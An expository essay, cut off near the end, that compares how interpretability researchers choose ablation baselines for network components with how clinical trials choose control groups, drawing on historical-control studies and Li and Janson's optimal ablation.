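# Choosing ablation baselines in neural network interpretability, compared with medicine's choice of control groups

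## What an ablation compares, and what a control group is

Ablation is an experimental method in neural network interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs. A researcher replaces the output of one part of a network while the network runs, then measures how much the network's behaviour changes. If the network can no longer finish a sentence correctly, that part was probably involved in finishing it. The ablation baseline is the rule for choosing the replacement. Researchers have used zeros, averages, values borrowed from other inputs and values found by optimisation, and the same part can look far more important under one rule than under another. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) lists the replacement value, the metric and the set of inputs used to produce the replacement as three choices that affect the outcome and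 that papers often leave implicit.

Clinical researchers have a similar problem. A patient who recovers after taking a drug might have recovered anyway, so a trial needs people who did not take it, and the result depends on who those people are, when doctors treated them and what they received instead. Medicine has a long record of making this choice both well and badly. Interpretability researchers may be able to learn from that record, but nobody has established that the comparison between the two fields holds.

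### How a transformer produces a prediction

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that most of this research concerns transformers, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In GPT-2 small, an early model that interpretability researchers still use heavily, the list has 768 numbers.

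Each position in the text then has its own running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel between layers that does no processing itself. The layers come in pairs, each with an attention layer and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer. An attention layer consists of several attention heads that work in parallel, and each head moves information from some positions in the text to others. An MLP layer transforms the information at each position separately. After the last pair, the network converts the vector at the final position into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable next token.

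If $h_0$ is the starting vector and the network has $L$ pairs of layers, the final state of the stream is a plain sum:

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} \left( \text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k \right)$$

The formula leaves out a rescaling step that most transformers apply before each layer. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can replace one term without modifying the rest of the model. But each later term is computed from the stream at that point, so a change in layer 3 alters what layers 4 to 12 read and therefore what they write. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a procedure that multiplies a component's output by a gate of 0 or 1 and leaves the learned weights unchanged. It explains that setting the gate to 0 removes both the component's direct contribution to the logits and its effect on every later layer.

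"Component" here means any part of a network that a researcher can intervene on: an attention head, an MLP layer, a single neuron, a token position, or a feature that another method has extracted from the network's internal states.

The researcher also needs a number to measure. A standard test prompt opens with "When Mary and John went to the store" and breaks off after "Mary gave the apple to". GPT-2 small completes it with "John". One common measure is the logit difference, the logit of "John" minus the logit of "Mary". It is large when the network gives "John" much more probability than "Mary", and zero when it gives them equal probability. Another is the loss, a penalty that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct token. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, use a variant of the loss that scores the altered network against the intact network's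 predictions instead of the correct answers. This suits their aim of explaining the network as it is, because a component responsible for a characteristic mistake also counts as important.

### Replacing a component's output

Call the network $M$, the prompt $x$, and the component's output on that prompt $A(x)$. In the intact run, the network processes $x$ with nothing replaced. In the ablated run, the researcher overwrites $A(x)$ with a replacement value $a$ and lets everything downstream recompute. Li and Janson write this second run as $M_A(x, a)$. With $P$ as the chosen measure of performance, averaged over many prompts, the effect of the ablation is

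$$\Delta = P(\text{component replaced}) - P(\text{intact run})$$

If $P$ is a loss, damage makes $\Delta$ positive. If $P$ is a logit difference or an accuracy, damage makes it negative.

The word "ablation" comes from surgery, where it means the removal of tissue, and the surgical picture is slightly misleading. Layer 4 of GPT-2 small reads 768 numbers at each position, and it goes on reading 768 numbers whatever a researcher has done to layer 3. There is no way to hand it an absence. Setting a head's output to zero may look like one, but zero is a value like any other, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect it to be a neutral state for a component. So every ablation needs a rule for choosing $a$. Four rules cover most of the literature:

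| Rule | Replacement value $a$ | What goes in |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | $0$ | A vector of zeros |
| Mean ablation | $\mathbb{E}[A(X')]$, with $X'$ ranging over a reference set | The component's average output |
| Resample ablation | $A(X')$, with $X'$ drawn at random, independently of $x$ | The component's actual output on some other prompt |
| Counterfactual ablation | $A(\pi(x))$, with $\pi(x)$ a prompt built to match $x$ | The component's output on a near-copy of the prompt |

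A fifth rule, optimal ablation, searches for the constant that does the least damage.

Mean ablation covers several rules, which differ in the reference set used to compute the mean. According to Li and Janson, Ghorbani and Zou averaged over the training distribution. Li and Janson's formula averages over prompts for the task under study, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* averages over altered versions of those prompts. Two papers can therefore both report mean ablation of the same head but use different replacement vectors.

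In resample and counterfactual ablation, the replacement value comes from another prompt, called the donor prompt. Resample ablation draws the donor at random. In counterfactual ablation, the researcher constructs it to keep nearly everything about the original prompt and change only the detail under study. For the Mary and John sentence, Wang and colleagues, who introduced the task, swapped in other names at random and left the rest of the sentence unchanged. Terminology varies between papers, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* uses "resample ablation" for replacement from a paired, matched prompt, which is counterfactual ablation in the table above.

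An example with invented numbers shows how much the rules can differ. Suppose a component writes a single number into the stream, 12 when the right answer is the second person named and 8 when it is the first. The reference set has equal numbers of both kinds of sentence. The intact value on the Mary and John prompt is 12.

- Zero ablation moves it by 12.
- Mean ablation puts in 10 and moves it by 2.
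- Resample ablation draws another 12 half the time, which changes nothing, and an 8 the other half, which moves it by 4.
- Counterfactual ablation, with a donor prompt that begins "When John and Mary went to the store", puts in 8 and moves it by 4 every time.

If the later layers only passed this number on to the logits, the same component on the same prompt would score 12, 2, an average of 2, or 4, depending on the ablation rule. All of these scores are calculated correctly. Most of the 12 is a constant that the component writes on every prompt, which zero ablation includes in the score and the other rules don't. Whether that constant counts as part of what the component does depends on what the researcher wanted to know. Real later layers also do more than pass the number on, so a value they have never received before can have effects out of proportion to its size.

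### Necessity tests and sufficiency tests

Researchers use ablation in two ways. In a necessity test, they ablate the component of interest and check whether the behaviour persists. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) traces the method for attention heads to Michel and colleagues, who in 2019 set the output of each of the 144 heads in the language model BERT to zero, one at a time. For most heads, this made little difference on the tasks they tried.

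In a sufficiency test, the researcher starts with a proposed circuit, a small set of components and connections that supposedly carries out the task, and ablates every other component by replacing its output. The circuit is sufficient if it still produces the behaviour on its own. Its faithfulness is the share of the intact network's behaviour that it reproduces. *Retrieval and competition* (2026), a study of how a protein model begins a protein sequence, zeroed all components except a chosen subset and checked whether that subset could reproduce the behaviour.

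Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, ran both tests on a model with GPT-2 small's architecture, counting single MLP neurons and single channels of attention heads as components. For one prediction, thirteen components were necessary, since removing them changed the answer but removing thirteen random components did not. Eight were sufficient for the model to produce the same token with every other component at that position set to zero. Keeping eight random components instead did not preserve the token on any of 115 predictions.

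Fewer components suffice for the prediction than are needed for it, probably because contributions to a logit can be positive or negative. Oskin found that, on this model, the components pushing against the predicted token add up to about twenty times the net push in its favour. A necessity test leaves that opposition in place, while a sufficiency test removes it along with everything else, so a smaller set is enough to produce the prediction.

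The choice of baseline also matters much more for the sufficiency test than for the necessity test. Oskin's necessity test replaces thirteen outputs. The model's dimensions imply about 46,000 such components at each position, so the sufficiency test replaces nearly all of them at once, and the circuit has to work in surroundings that consist almost entirely of replacement values. The same eight components therefore have a rather different task when those values are zeros than when they are averages. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes work by Gao and colleagues that used averages, in the form of mean ablation, for both the necessity and the sufficiency test on specially trained sparse transformers.

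### What a control group is for

In medicine, a control group is a set of patients who do not receive the treatment being tested. Researchers compare their outcomes with those of the patients who do. According to *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), the US Food and Drug Administration's edition of an international guideline, control groups have one major purpose, which is to separate outcomes caused by the treatment from outcomes with other causes, such as the natural course of the disease, the expectations of patients and observers, or other treatment. The control group's experience shows "what would have happened to patients" without the new drug. The European Medicines Agency's page for the guideline, *ICH E10 Choice of control group in clinical trials*, still lists it as the current effective version.

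Most diseases run different courses in different patients, so doctors can't compare each treated patient with a known outcome. They need to choose a control group, and the FDA classifies control groups based on two decisions.

One decision is how to form the control group. Randomisation divides a single pool of patients by chance into those who get the treatment and those who get the alternative. This prevents systematic differences between the groups, including ones nobody has thought to measure. A concurrent control is a comparison group that researchers follow over the same period as the treated patients; the FDA also expects it to come from the same population and be part of the same trial. A historical control is a group that doctors treated earlier, often when diagnosis and supporting care were different. It is one kind of external control, which is any comparison group from outside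 the trial.

These terms overlap more than they seem to. FDA's draft guidance *Considerations for the Design and Conduct of Externally Controlled Trials* (2023) allows for an external control group from the same period but another setting, and calls that group "concurrent" too. Patients in a different hospital in the same year may have little else in common with the treated group. The US regulation *Adequate and well-controlled studies* (FDA, 2010) usually reserves historical controls for special circumstances, because researchers generally cannot assess past patients as well as present ones.

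The other decision is what the control patients receive. They may receive nothing, or a placebo, which looks identical to the drug but lacks the active ingredient. If the treatment is an operation or a device, they may receive a sham procedure, in which the surgeon might make the incision but leave out the step that is supposed to cure the patient. They may also receive the standard treatment, which is called an active control. Patients in a placebo group may still be treated, since in many trials everyone gets the standard therapy plus either the drug or the placebo.

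The choice of control group determines what a trial measures. Comparing a drug with no treatment measures the effect of the whole experience of being treated, including the attention and the hope. Comparing it with a placebo removes those influences and isolates the drug's pharmacological action. Comparing it with standard treatment shows whether it is better than the old drug. The same drug could do well in the first comparison and poorly in the third without contradiction.

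### The two comparisons in every ablation

An ablation compares a network's ablated run with its intact run. This comparison is exact in a way that no clinical comparison can be. A patient cannot both take a drug and not take it, so clinical researchers have to infer the missing outcome from other people. An interpretability researcher can run the same network twice on the same prompt, once intact and once with one component's output replaced. Apart from tiny rounding differences on some hardware, the replacement causes every difference between the two runs. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) contrasts networks with weather, brains and economies because researchers can measure and manipulate a network's internal variables "with perfect precision and accuracy". Randomisation is unnecessary here because there are no unknown differences between the two runs for it to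 balance.

But researchers are seldom interested in the replacement itself. They want to know what the component contributes, which requires a comparison with a network that lacks it. Li and Janson ask how well the model could have done on the task without the component if all its other parts were held fixed. No such network exists, and training a new one without the component wouldn't provide it, because training would distribute the computation differently among the remaining parts. The experiment would then describe the new network instead of the original. Researchers therefore run the original network with a replacement value where the component's output would be, and use that value to represent the component's absence.

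A line of arithmetic separates the two comparisons. Write $P_{\text{intact}}$ for the performance of the intact network, $P_a$ for its performance with replacement value $a$, and $P_{\text{absent}}$ for the performance of the imagined network. Then

$$P_a - P_{\text{intact}} = \left( P_{\text{absent}} - P_{\text{intact}} \right) + \left( P_a - P_{\text{absent}} \right)$$

The left side is the measured effect, which is exact for any given set of prompts. The first bracket on the right is what the researcher wants to know, and the second is the error from using $a$ as a stand-in. Nobody can run the imagined network, so nobody can observe how the measured effect divides between the brackets. Using more prompts gives a more precise estimate of the left side but doesn't show how it divides. Trialists call this kind of error bias. If a trial's control patients are badly chosen, adding more patients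 chosen the same way makes the result more precise without removing the bias.

The intact run is the control when we measure the effect of the replacement, since nothing has been done to it, and in this respect interpretability already has better controls than medicine will ever have. But when we measure the component's contribution, the control is the ablated run. The component's ordinary output corresponds to the treatment, the ablated run to the control patient who goes without it, and the replacement value to whatever that patient receives instead. A replacement value that itself disrupts the network is then like a placebo that makes people ill, because it makes the control group do worse and so makes the treatment look more effective than it is.

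If that correspondence is sound, medicine's other decision should also have a counterpart in the choice of where the replacement value comes from. A researcher might compute a component's mean output once, store it, and reuse it in later experiments with different prompts or an updated version of the model. That resembles a historical control. Or the researcher might produce the replacement value within the experiment itself, from matched prompts and the same model version. This second practice can be called a "concurrent baseline", a term coined for the comparison with medicine and not established in either field. The term also covers null interventions from the same experiment, which are ablations of random or matched components that show what any comparable disturbance would do. Oskin's random sets of thirteen and eight are examples.

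The analogy is imperfect because hospitals change from one year to the next, while a network with fixed weights does not. A stored mean is therefore not a problem just because it is old, but it can mislead if it was computed with different prompts or weights from those used in the experiment.

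## What medicine found when it compared historical with concurrent controls

In a historically controlled study, write $T_{\text{now}}$ for the survival rate of the patients on the new treatment and $C_{\text{then}}$ for that of the earlier patients on the standard treatment. The study has no group of present-day patients on the standard treatment. If it had one, with survival rate $C_{\text{now}}$, then

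$$T_{\text{now}} - C_{\text{then}} = \left( T_{\text{now}} - C_{\text{now}} \right) + \left( C_{\text{now}} - C_{\text{then}} \right)$$

The left side is the benefit the investigators report. $T_{\text{now}} - C_{\text{now}}$ is the benefit of the treatment, provided the two present-day groups are alike. $C_{\text{now}} - C_{\text{then}}$ is how much survival would have changed between the two periods without any new treatment. If survival on the old treatment has risen by ten percentage points, a new drug that is no better than the old treatment will appear to save ten more patients in every hundred.

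The equation for ablations has the same form, but medical researchers can measure the error term. A randomised trial includes the concurrent control group that a historical comparison lacks, so researchers can compare that group with earlier control groups.

Some doctors understood the problem with historical controls long before anyone measured it. Adolf Bingel, a physician in Braunschweig, treated alternate diphtheria patients with antitoxin serum and the others with ordinary horse serum. In his 1918 report, which Chalmers (2001) translates in *Comparing like with like*, he considered it "absolutely inadmissible" to use one serum for a year and the other the next, and then compare the results, because diphtheria epidemics vary so much.

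### How an earlier control group biases a result

Patients in a new study may be less ill than the historical controls. Suppose that 20 of the 100 patients in an old series were already dying when they arrived, and that 50 of the other 80 survived, so the survival rate for the whole series was 50%. Doctors running a new study leave out patients who are close to death, perhaps because the treatment is gruelling. If the treatment has no effect, 50 of every 80 patients will still survive, but the survival rate will now be 62.5%. Peto, Pike and colleagues (1976), in *Design and analysis of randomized clinical trials requiring prolonged observation*, warn that omitting even a few old or moribund patients can make a big difference, and that doctors may do it without realising. They suggest comparing only the patients in each series who were still alive after six months. If survival from then on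 is the same in both, the apparent benefit probably comes from leaving out the sickest patients.

A hospital's patients can also change without deliberate selection. Other doctors may start referring different cases to it. *Management of trials in the development of cancer chemotherapy* (1978) notes that patients may also come to university centres earlier when they expect treatment to work, so a new treatment's reputation can improve its results.

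Other parts of care also improve over time. Moroz, Wilson and colleagues (2014), in *Comparison of anticipated and actual control group outcomes in randomised trials*, list better antibiotics, blood products, surgery and radiotherapy among the changes over the years in children's cancer care. Peto and colleagues add that doctors become more skilled at using a potent drug. Comparing a new treatment with old records counts the benefits of all these improvements as effects of the treatment.

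Changes in diagnosis are harder to spot because they can raise survival figures without anyone living longer. If doctors find a tumour a year earlier and the patient dies on the same date, survival from diagnosis is a year longer. Better scans also cause stage migration. They reveal small spread in patients whom doctors would previously have classed as having early disease, and these patients move to the advanced group. Because they were the sickest of the early patients but are healthier than most advanced patients, average survival rises in both groups. A drug tested on either group will then look better than it is when compared with the old records. New scans can also change what counts as a response to treatment, so the outcome is no longer measured the same way in both periods.

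Finally, investigators can choose the old series after they know how the new patients did, whereas a randomised trial fixes its control group before anyone knows the results. Suppose published survival rates on the standard treatment run from 40% to 55%, and 50% of the new patients survive. The new treatment looks better than the standard one if the investigator compares it with the 40% series, but worse if they use the 55% series, and they can usually find a respectable reason for either choice.

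Most of these changes favour the new treatment because medicine tends to improve, but not all do. If a hospital becomes known for taking difficult cases, its results will get worse over time, and its historical controls will make a good treatment look poor.

### Patients on the same treatment at different times

The most direct way to measure $C_{\text{now}} - C_{\text{then}}$ is to compare two groups that received the same treatment in different periods. The statistician Stuart Pocock collected 19 cases in which the same cancer centres ran consecutive trials in the same disease and kept one treatment unchanged between them. These conditions were close to ideal for historical controls, but the groups still differed. Peto and colleagues report that 10 of the 19 comparisons gave a P-value below 0.2, where chance would produce about four, and three gave a P-value below 0.02, where chance would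 produce fewer than one. (A P-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if only chance is at work.) Testing Treatments, a guide for general readers, describes what is probably the same collection, with death rates in the later group ranging from 24% lower to 46% higher.

In *A comparison of randomized concurrent control groups with matched historical control groups*, Diehl and Perry (1986) matched control groups from randomised cancer trials with historical groups for disease, stage and length of follow-up. Of 43 matched pairs, 18 differed by more than 10 percentage points in survival or relapse-free survival, and about nine differed by more than 20. In 17 of the 18, the patients in the randomised trial did better. If both directions were equally likely, a result at least this lopsided in favour of the randomised groups would occur about once in 14,000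 times. Matching on the obvious factors therefore often left a large error, which nearly always made the historical patients look worse.

Moroz and colleagues measured the same thing indirectly in children's cancers, where historical controls are common because the diseases are rare. Investigators planning a randomised trial have to predict how the control group will do to calculate how many patients they need. Moroz and colleagues reasoned that the same investigators would have used that prediction as the control result in a historically controlled study, so they compared predicted with observed outcomes in 47 control groups. The controls did better than predicted in 34 groups, worse in 12 and as predicted in one. The average difference was 3.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 7.0).

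The average error of 3.8 points matters because the benefits of most new treatments are also small. The median benefit of the new treatments was 2.0 points when measured against the randomised controls and 6.5 when measured against the predictions. Individual errors ranged from 23 points below the prediction to 34 above it, so investigators can't correct a historical comparison by subtracting 3.8. The largest error came from the oldest trial, published in 1976, which tested cyclophosphamide in children with neuroblastoma, a tumour of nerve tissue. Its investigators expected 50% of the control patients to be free of relapse after two years, and 84% were. They wrote that they would have credited the drug with this improvement if they had used historical controls.

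One weakness of the method is that a planning figure may be a rough guess, and the trial reports seldom gave the number of patients behind it. Only 48 of the 107 randomised comparisons that Moroz and colleagues found gave enough detail to use. They also cite a survey by Charles and colleagues in which the median control group did 2% worse than predicted, in relative terms, while the median in the childhood cancer trials was 7.5% better. Moroz and colleagues suspect that trials in rare diseases recruit slowly and rely on older data, which would leave more time for things to change.

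### Therapies that researchers studied both ways

In *Randomized versus historical controls for clinical trials*, Sacks, Chalmers and Smith (1982) found six therapies that different researchers had tested with both historical and randomised controls. The therapy was favoured in 44 of 56 historically controlled trials (79%), compared with 10 of 50 randomised trials (20%). Treated patients did about equally well in both kinds of trial, but historical control patients generally did worse than randomised ones, so the disagreement came mainly from the control groups.

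In a 1983 follow-up, they estimated the sensitivity and specificity of each design. Sensitivity is the proportion of effective treatments that a design identifies, and specificity is the proportion of ineffective ones that it rejects. Neither can be calculated from the 1982 percentages without knowing which therapies work. If all six therapies were useless, historically controlled trials had a specificity of 21% and randomised trials one of 80%. If all six worked, historically controlled trials had a sensitivity of 79% and randomised trials one of 20%.

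The second possibility is plausible, because many randomised trials are too small. Peto and colleagues calculated that a trial in which about 25 patients die has only a 25% chance of detecting a treatment that prevents a third of deaths. With about 250 deaths, the chance rises above 95%. Fifty small trials of moderately effective therapies could therefore have produced close to ten positive results. But small trial size doesn't explain why the historical controls did worse than the randomised ones, and that difference is the stronger evidence of bias in the 1982 comparison.

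Pooling trials partly overcomes the problem of small samples. *Chemotherapy for carcinoma of the esophagus* (Bhansali, 1996) pooled studies of cisplatin-based chemotherapy added to surgery or radiotherapy for oesophageal cancer, analysing 8 historically controlled studies separately from 12 randomised trials. The odds ratio for death was 0.32 with historical controls (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.42) and 0.96 in the randomised trials (0.75 to 1.22). An odds ratio of 1 means no effect. If half of the patients would die without chemotherapy, 0.32 means that about 24% die with it and 0.96 means that about 49% do. Chemotherapy could still have a modest benefit given the randomised result, but the two intervals are far from overlapping, so small samples can't explain the difference.

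Investigators could try to use statistics to correct for differences between old and new patients. Deeks, Dinnes and colleagues (2003) tested this in *Evaluating non-randomised intervention studies* without comparing unrelated studies. They took the individual records of two large randomised trials, one in stroke and one in carotid artery surgery, and built artificial non-randomised studies by selecting treated patients and controls from different periods or centres. They could then see how far each artificial study's result was from the randomised result.

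Historical controls produced a consistent bias, whose direction depended on whether the trial had recruited sicker or healthier patients as time went on. Controls from the same period but another centre made the results more erratic, because patients differed haphazardly between centres. None of the four methods of adjustment dealt adequately with either problem. Logistic regression, a standard way to adjust for factors such as age and severity, made the bias worse on average. Propensity score methods, which compare patients with a similar chance of receiving the treatment, did better but still failed in most situations. Deeks and colleagues concluded that a study can be seriously misleading even when its groups are similar on the important known factors. They had data from only two trials, and recommended repeating the exercise in other areas of medicine.

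### The case for historical controls

Gehan and Freireich argued in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1974 that historical controls could be adequate in cancer research if they were carefully chosen from the literature, the same institution or a preceding study. Peto and colleagues preferred randomisation but acknowledged that historical controls spare doctors a difficult conversation with patients, let every new patient receive the new treatment and provide a larger control group. *How study design affects outcomes in comparisons of therapy. I* (Colditz, Miller and Mosteller, 1989) cites a review by Gehan reporting that the accepted treatments for acute leukaemia had come more often from non-randomised trials than from randomised ones.

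*Management of trials in the development of cancer chemotherapy* rejects the matching argument because it requires investigators to know nearly everything that determines how patients respond. Researchers kept discovering new factors, and nobody can match patients on a factor that the old records don't contain. Even known factors can be out of balance. *Bias in treatment assignment in controlled clinical trials* (1983) examined 145 papers on treatments for heart attack. At least one factor that predicts outcome differed significantly between the groups in 58% of the trials with non-randomly chosen controls, compared with 14% of the trials in which the randomisation was concealed from the doctors.

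It is widely accepted that historical controls suffice when the effect is large enough. In January 1922 doctors injected Leonard Thompson, a 14-year-old with type 1 diabetes, with an extract containing insulin. *Virtual controls as an alternative to randomized controlled trials* recounts that his blood sugar fell and he survived, and that six more patients responded well in February. The disease had been reliably fatal, so $C_{\text{then}}$ was close to zero, and there was no reason to think $C_{\text{now}}$ was any different. That effect is far larger than the errors that Diehl and Perry or Moroz and colleagues measured. Peto and colleagues make the same exception for a treatment that cures almost everyone who would previously have died.

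For smaller effects, they suggest that a prudent reader would assume at least a 5 or 10% chance of a substantial systematic difference between the groups. Adding patients wouldn't remove that bias, so a reported P-value of 0.001 can't be taken literally.

They did see a use for old data in checking randomised trials. Suppose 1,200 small trials are in progress, and 1,000 of them compare treatments that are equally effective. By their figures, about 50 of those 1,000 will find a significant difference by chance, and about 50 of the other 200 will detect a real one. Half of the positive results are then false. If the randomised controls in a positive trial did much worse than earlier patients on the same treatment, the result is probably false. In the ordinary case, the best use of historical controls seems to be to check a concurrent control group.

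Two large surveys appear to show that study design matters less than this implies. Colditz and colleagues examined 128 comparisons of a new therapy with a standard one, published in medical journals in 1980, and estimated the probability that a random patient would do better on the new therapy, where 0.5 means no difference. The average was 0.61 in randomised trials with parallel groups and 0.65 in studies with external controls, which are mostly historical. But only 5 of the 128 comparisons had external controls, so Colditz and colleagues drew no firm conclusions about them.

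Only the non-random sequential study stood out in their data. In this design, the same patients take one treatment and then the other in an order that isn't random. These studies averaged 0.81. The average was predictably higher, at 0.94, where patients entered the study because the standard therapy had already failed them. Without those studies it was still 0.76, against 0.63 for the randomised version of the same design. Among randomised trials, the average also varied with blinding. It was 0.69 when patients or doctors knew who was getting which treatment, and 0.58 when neither did.

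The other survey is a 2014 Cochrane review. According to Lanza, Ravaud and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of Estimates between Cohort and Case–Control Studies in Meta-Analyses*, the review covered 1,583 meta-analyses and found little evidence of a significant difference between randomised and observational estimates.

This is compatible with the evidence against historical controls. Many observational studies follow patients who received different treatments over the same period, so changes over time don't bias them in one direction. Deeks and colleagues found that non-randomised concurrent controls mostly added scatter, which averages out across studies. If one study overstates a benefit by 20 points and another understates it by 20, the average error is zero even though both studies are badly wrong. A doctor deciding about one treatment usually has only a few studies of it, and their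 errors may not cancel.

Chalmers describes a pattern of this kind, which Kunz and Oxman named the "unpredictability paradox". Studies with weak protection against bias often differ from rigorous ones, but nobody can predict when, by how much or in which direction. Howick and Mebius (*In search of justification for the unpredictability paradox*, 2014) object that the claim is unfalsifiable, because both a difference in the average and the lack of one would count in favour of randomisation. The objection has force against arguments that rely on averages alone, but much less against Pocock's 19 comparisons or the resampling by Deeks and colleagues, because the scatter in both could have turned out no larger than expected by chance.

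### High-dose chemotherapy for breast cancer

The exception for large effects is hard to apply, because bias can also make an effect look large. In the late 1980s oncologists began treating breast cancer with doses of chemotherapy high enough to destroy the bone marrow. They removed some of the patient's marrow or blood stem cells beforehand and returned them afterwards. In 1993 a group at Duke University led by William Peters reported on 85 women whose cancer had spread to ten or more lymph nodes. After about two and a half years, 72% were alive without a relapse. Among similar women in three trials of ordinary chemotherapy, the figure was between 38% and 52%.

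Even if the treatment had no effect, selection and better staging would each have widened the gap, which at 20 to 34 points looked too big to be an accident. The women who received high-dose treatment had to be fit enough to withstand it, and extensive scans had excluded anyone with detectable distant spread. Women in the comparison trials had not all gone through the same tests.

Tens of thousands of women had the treatment during the 1990s. Patients sued insurers that refused to pay for it, and some American states required coverage. Randomised trials recruited slowly, partly because women could get the treatment outside a trial, without risking assignment to the control group.

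The results were mostly disappointing. Stadtmauer and colleagues published a trial of women with metastatic cancer in 2000, in which 32% of the high-dose group and 38% of the conventional group were alive after three years. Peters and his colleagues ran their own randomised trial in women with many affected lymph nodes, comparing the high dose with an intermediate dose of the same drugs. After five years, 61% of the high-dose group and 58% of the other group were free of relapse, and 71% of each group were alive. More than thirty women died from the high-dose treatment. The South African oncologist Werner Bezwoda had reported large benefits from randomised trials, but an audit in 2000 found that he had misrepresented his data. A later analysis that pooled the trials in women at high risk of relapse found somewhat fewer relapses with high-dose treatment but no clear gain in survival.

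## Deletion, spoofing and the least damaging replacement

Historical control patients usually did worse than concurrent ones, which made new treatments look more effective than they were. Ablation similarly overstates a component's importance when the replacement value itself harms the network. Li and Janson divide the damage into two parts, which they call deletion and spoofing, and propose a replacement value that minimizes spoofing.

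### Two kinds of damage

Deletion is the loss of information about the prompt. A component's output may contain something that later layers use, such as which of two names came second, and a replacement that doesn't depend on the prompt removes it.

Spoofing is damage from the information the replacement adds. The replacement may fit a different prompt, so that later layers process "Mary and John" as if it were "John and Mary". Or it may conflict with what other components have taken from the prompt. Later layers then receive a combination that never occurred in training, so they were not trained to respond to it reasonably.

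Li and Janson illustrate the difference with a network that has only two possible prompts and depends entirely on one component to tell them apart. The intact network gives probability 1 to the correct label. Without this information, a network that responded sensibly would give each label a probability of 0.5. The loss, which they measure by KL divergence (how far one probability distribution is from another), would then be log 2, or about 0.69. But if a researcher inserts the component's output from the other prompt, the network gives probability 1 to the wrong label and the loss is infinite, with deletion accounting for only 0.69 of it.

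Deletion corresponds roughly to the $P_{\text{absent}} - P_{\text{intact}}$ part of a measured effect, and spoofing to the $P_a - P_{\text{absent}}$ part.

Researchers more often describe the problem as off-distribution states, meaning internal states unlike any that occurred in training. Li and Janson consider this description too imprecise. A neuron's value can usually be predicted almost exactly from the values of others in its layer, so changing it alone nearly always creates a combination that would never otherwise occur. Some of these combinations are harmless, because later layers respond to the replacement just as they would to the original. An ordinary value can also spoof, as in the example with two prompts, where the inserted value was one that the component routinely produces.

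Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) later made a similar distinction in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. They found that three common kinds of intervention shift internal states away from their natural distribution. They call a shift harmless if it doesn't affect later layers and pernicious if it activates pathways that are inactive on natural inputs. They stress that the harm depends on what the researcher is claiming. They also show why borrowing values from real prompts doesn't guarantee a realistic state. If a network's states all lie within a circle of radius $r$, combining one coordinate from each of two states on its edge can produce a state $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre, outside the circle.

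### Total ablation and the optimal constant

Li and Janson call an ablation total if the replacement value is statistically independent of the prompt. Zero, mean and resample ablation qualify. Counterfactual ablation doesn't, because its replacement values come from a near-copy of the original prompt and still carry information about the original. Adding random noise to a component's output is also only a partial ablation, since some of the original output remains.

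Every total ablation of a component deletes the same thing, namely everything it carried about the prompt. If two total ablations of the same component do different amounts of damage, the excess must therefore be spoofing. This is the case for using the least damaging one. Write $\mathcal{L}$ for the loss and $M_A(X, a)$ for the network's prediction on prompt $X$ with the component fixed at $a$. The average loss for a given constant is

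$$g(a) = \mathbb{E}_X \, \mathcal{L}\big(M_A(X, a),\, M(X)\big)$$

and optimal ablation uses the constant $a^*$ that makes $g(a)$ smallest. Because the loss scores the ablated network against the intact network's own predictions, the intact network has a loss of zero, and $g(a)$ is also the gap $\Delta$ between the two.

No total ablation can produce a smaller gap than $a^*$. The proof is short:

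1. A total ablation picks its replacement $A$ without regard to the prompt. Zero and mean ablation pick the same value every time, and resample ablation picks at random.
2. Take only the runs in which it picked some particular value $a$. The choice ignored the prompt, so these runs contain a fair sample of all prompts, and their average loss is $g(a)$.
3. The overall gap is the average of these averages, $\Delta = \mathbb{E}_A[g(A)]$.
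4. By definition, $g(a)$ is never below $g(a^*)$. An average of numbers that are all at least $g(a^*)$ is also at least $g(a^*)$, so $\Delta_{\text{opt}} \leq \Delta$.

Step 2 fails for counterfactual ablation because the runs with a given replacement value contain a skewed sample of prompts, those whose near-copies produce that value. The counterfactual gap can therefore be larger or smaller than the optimal one. The proof shows that anything another total ablation adds to the optimal gap is spoofing, but it doesn't show that the optimal gap itself comes entirely from deletion.

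No formula gives $a^*$ for a real network, so Li and Janson search for it by stochastic gradient descent. They start from the component's mean output on the task. On each small batch of prompts, they calculate how a slight change to each number in the constant would affect the loss, then shift every number in the direction that lowers it. The network's weights stay fixed. For an attention head in GPT-2 small, they fit 64 numbers per position instead of 768, because the head's output is limited to a 64-dimensional part of the residual stream and the constant should be limited to the same part.

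*Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024) gives a similar account, in which ablation removes information and also adds noise by pushing the network off-distribution. It suggests a constant that is easier to compute, the value that a neuron takes most often. The intact language model Mistral 7B predicted 60.1% of tokens correctly. With a random half of its attention neurons ablated, it predicted 51.3% correctly using this "peak" value, 49.7% using means and 48.0% using zeros. Using values taken from random or machine-generated text, it predicted between 17.9% and 27.0%.

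The best choice varied between models, though. In RoBERTa, with 90% of the neurons ablated, values from random tokens gave a loss of 11.3, while the three constants gave between 13.0 and 13.5. The proof above shows that some fixed set of values must do at least as well as the random tokens did on average, so none of the three constants was close to the best possible constant.

### Three small networks

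Three invented networks, each defined by one line of arithmetic, show how the rules can disagree. The loss is the squared difference between the ablated and intact outputs.

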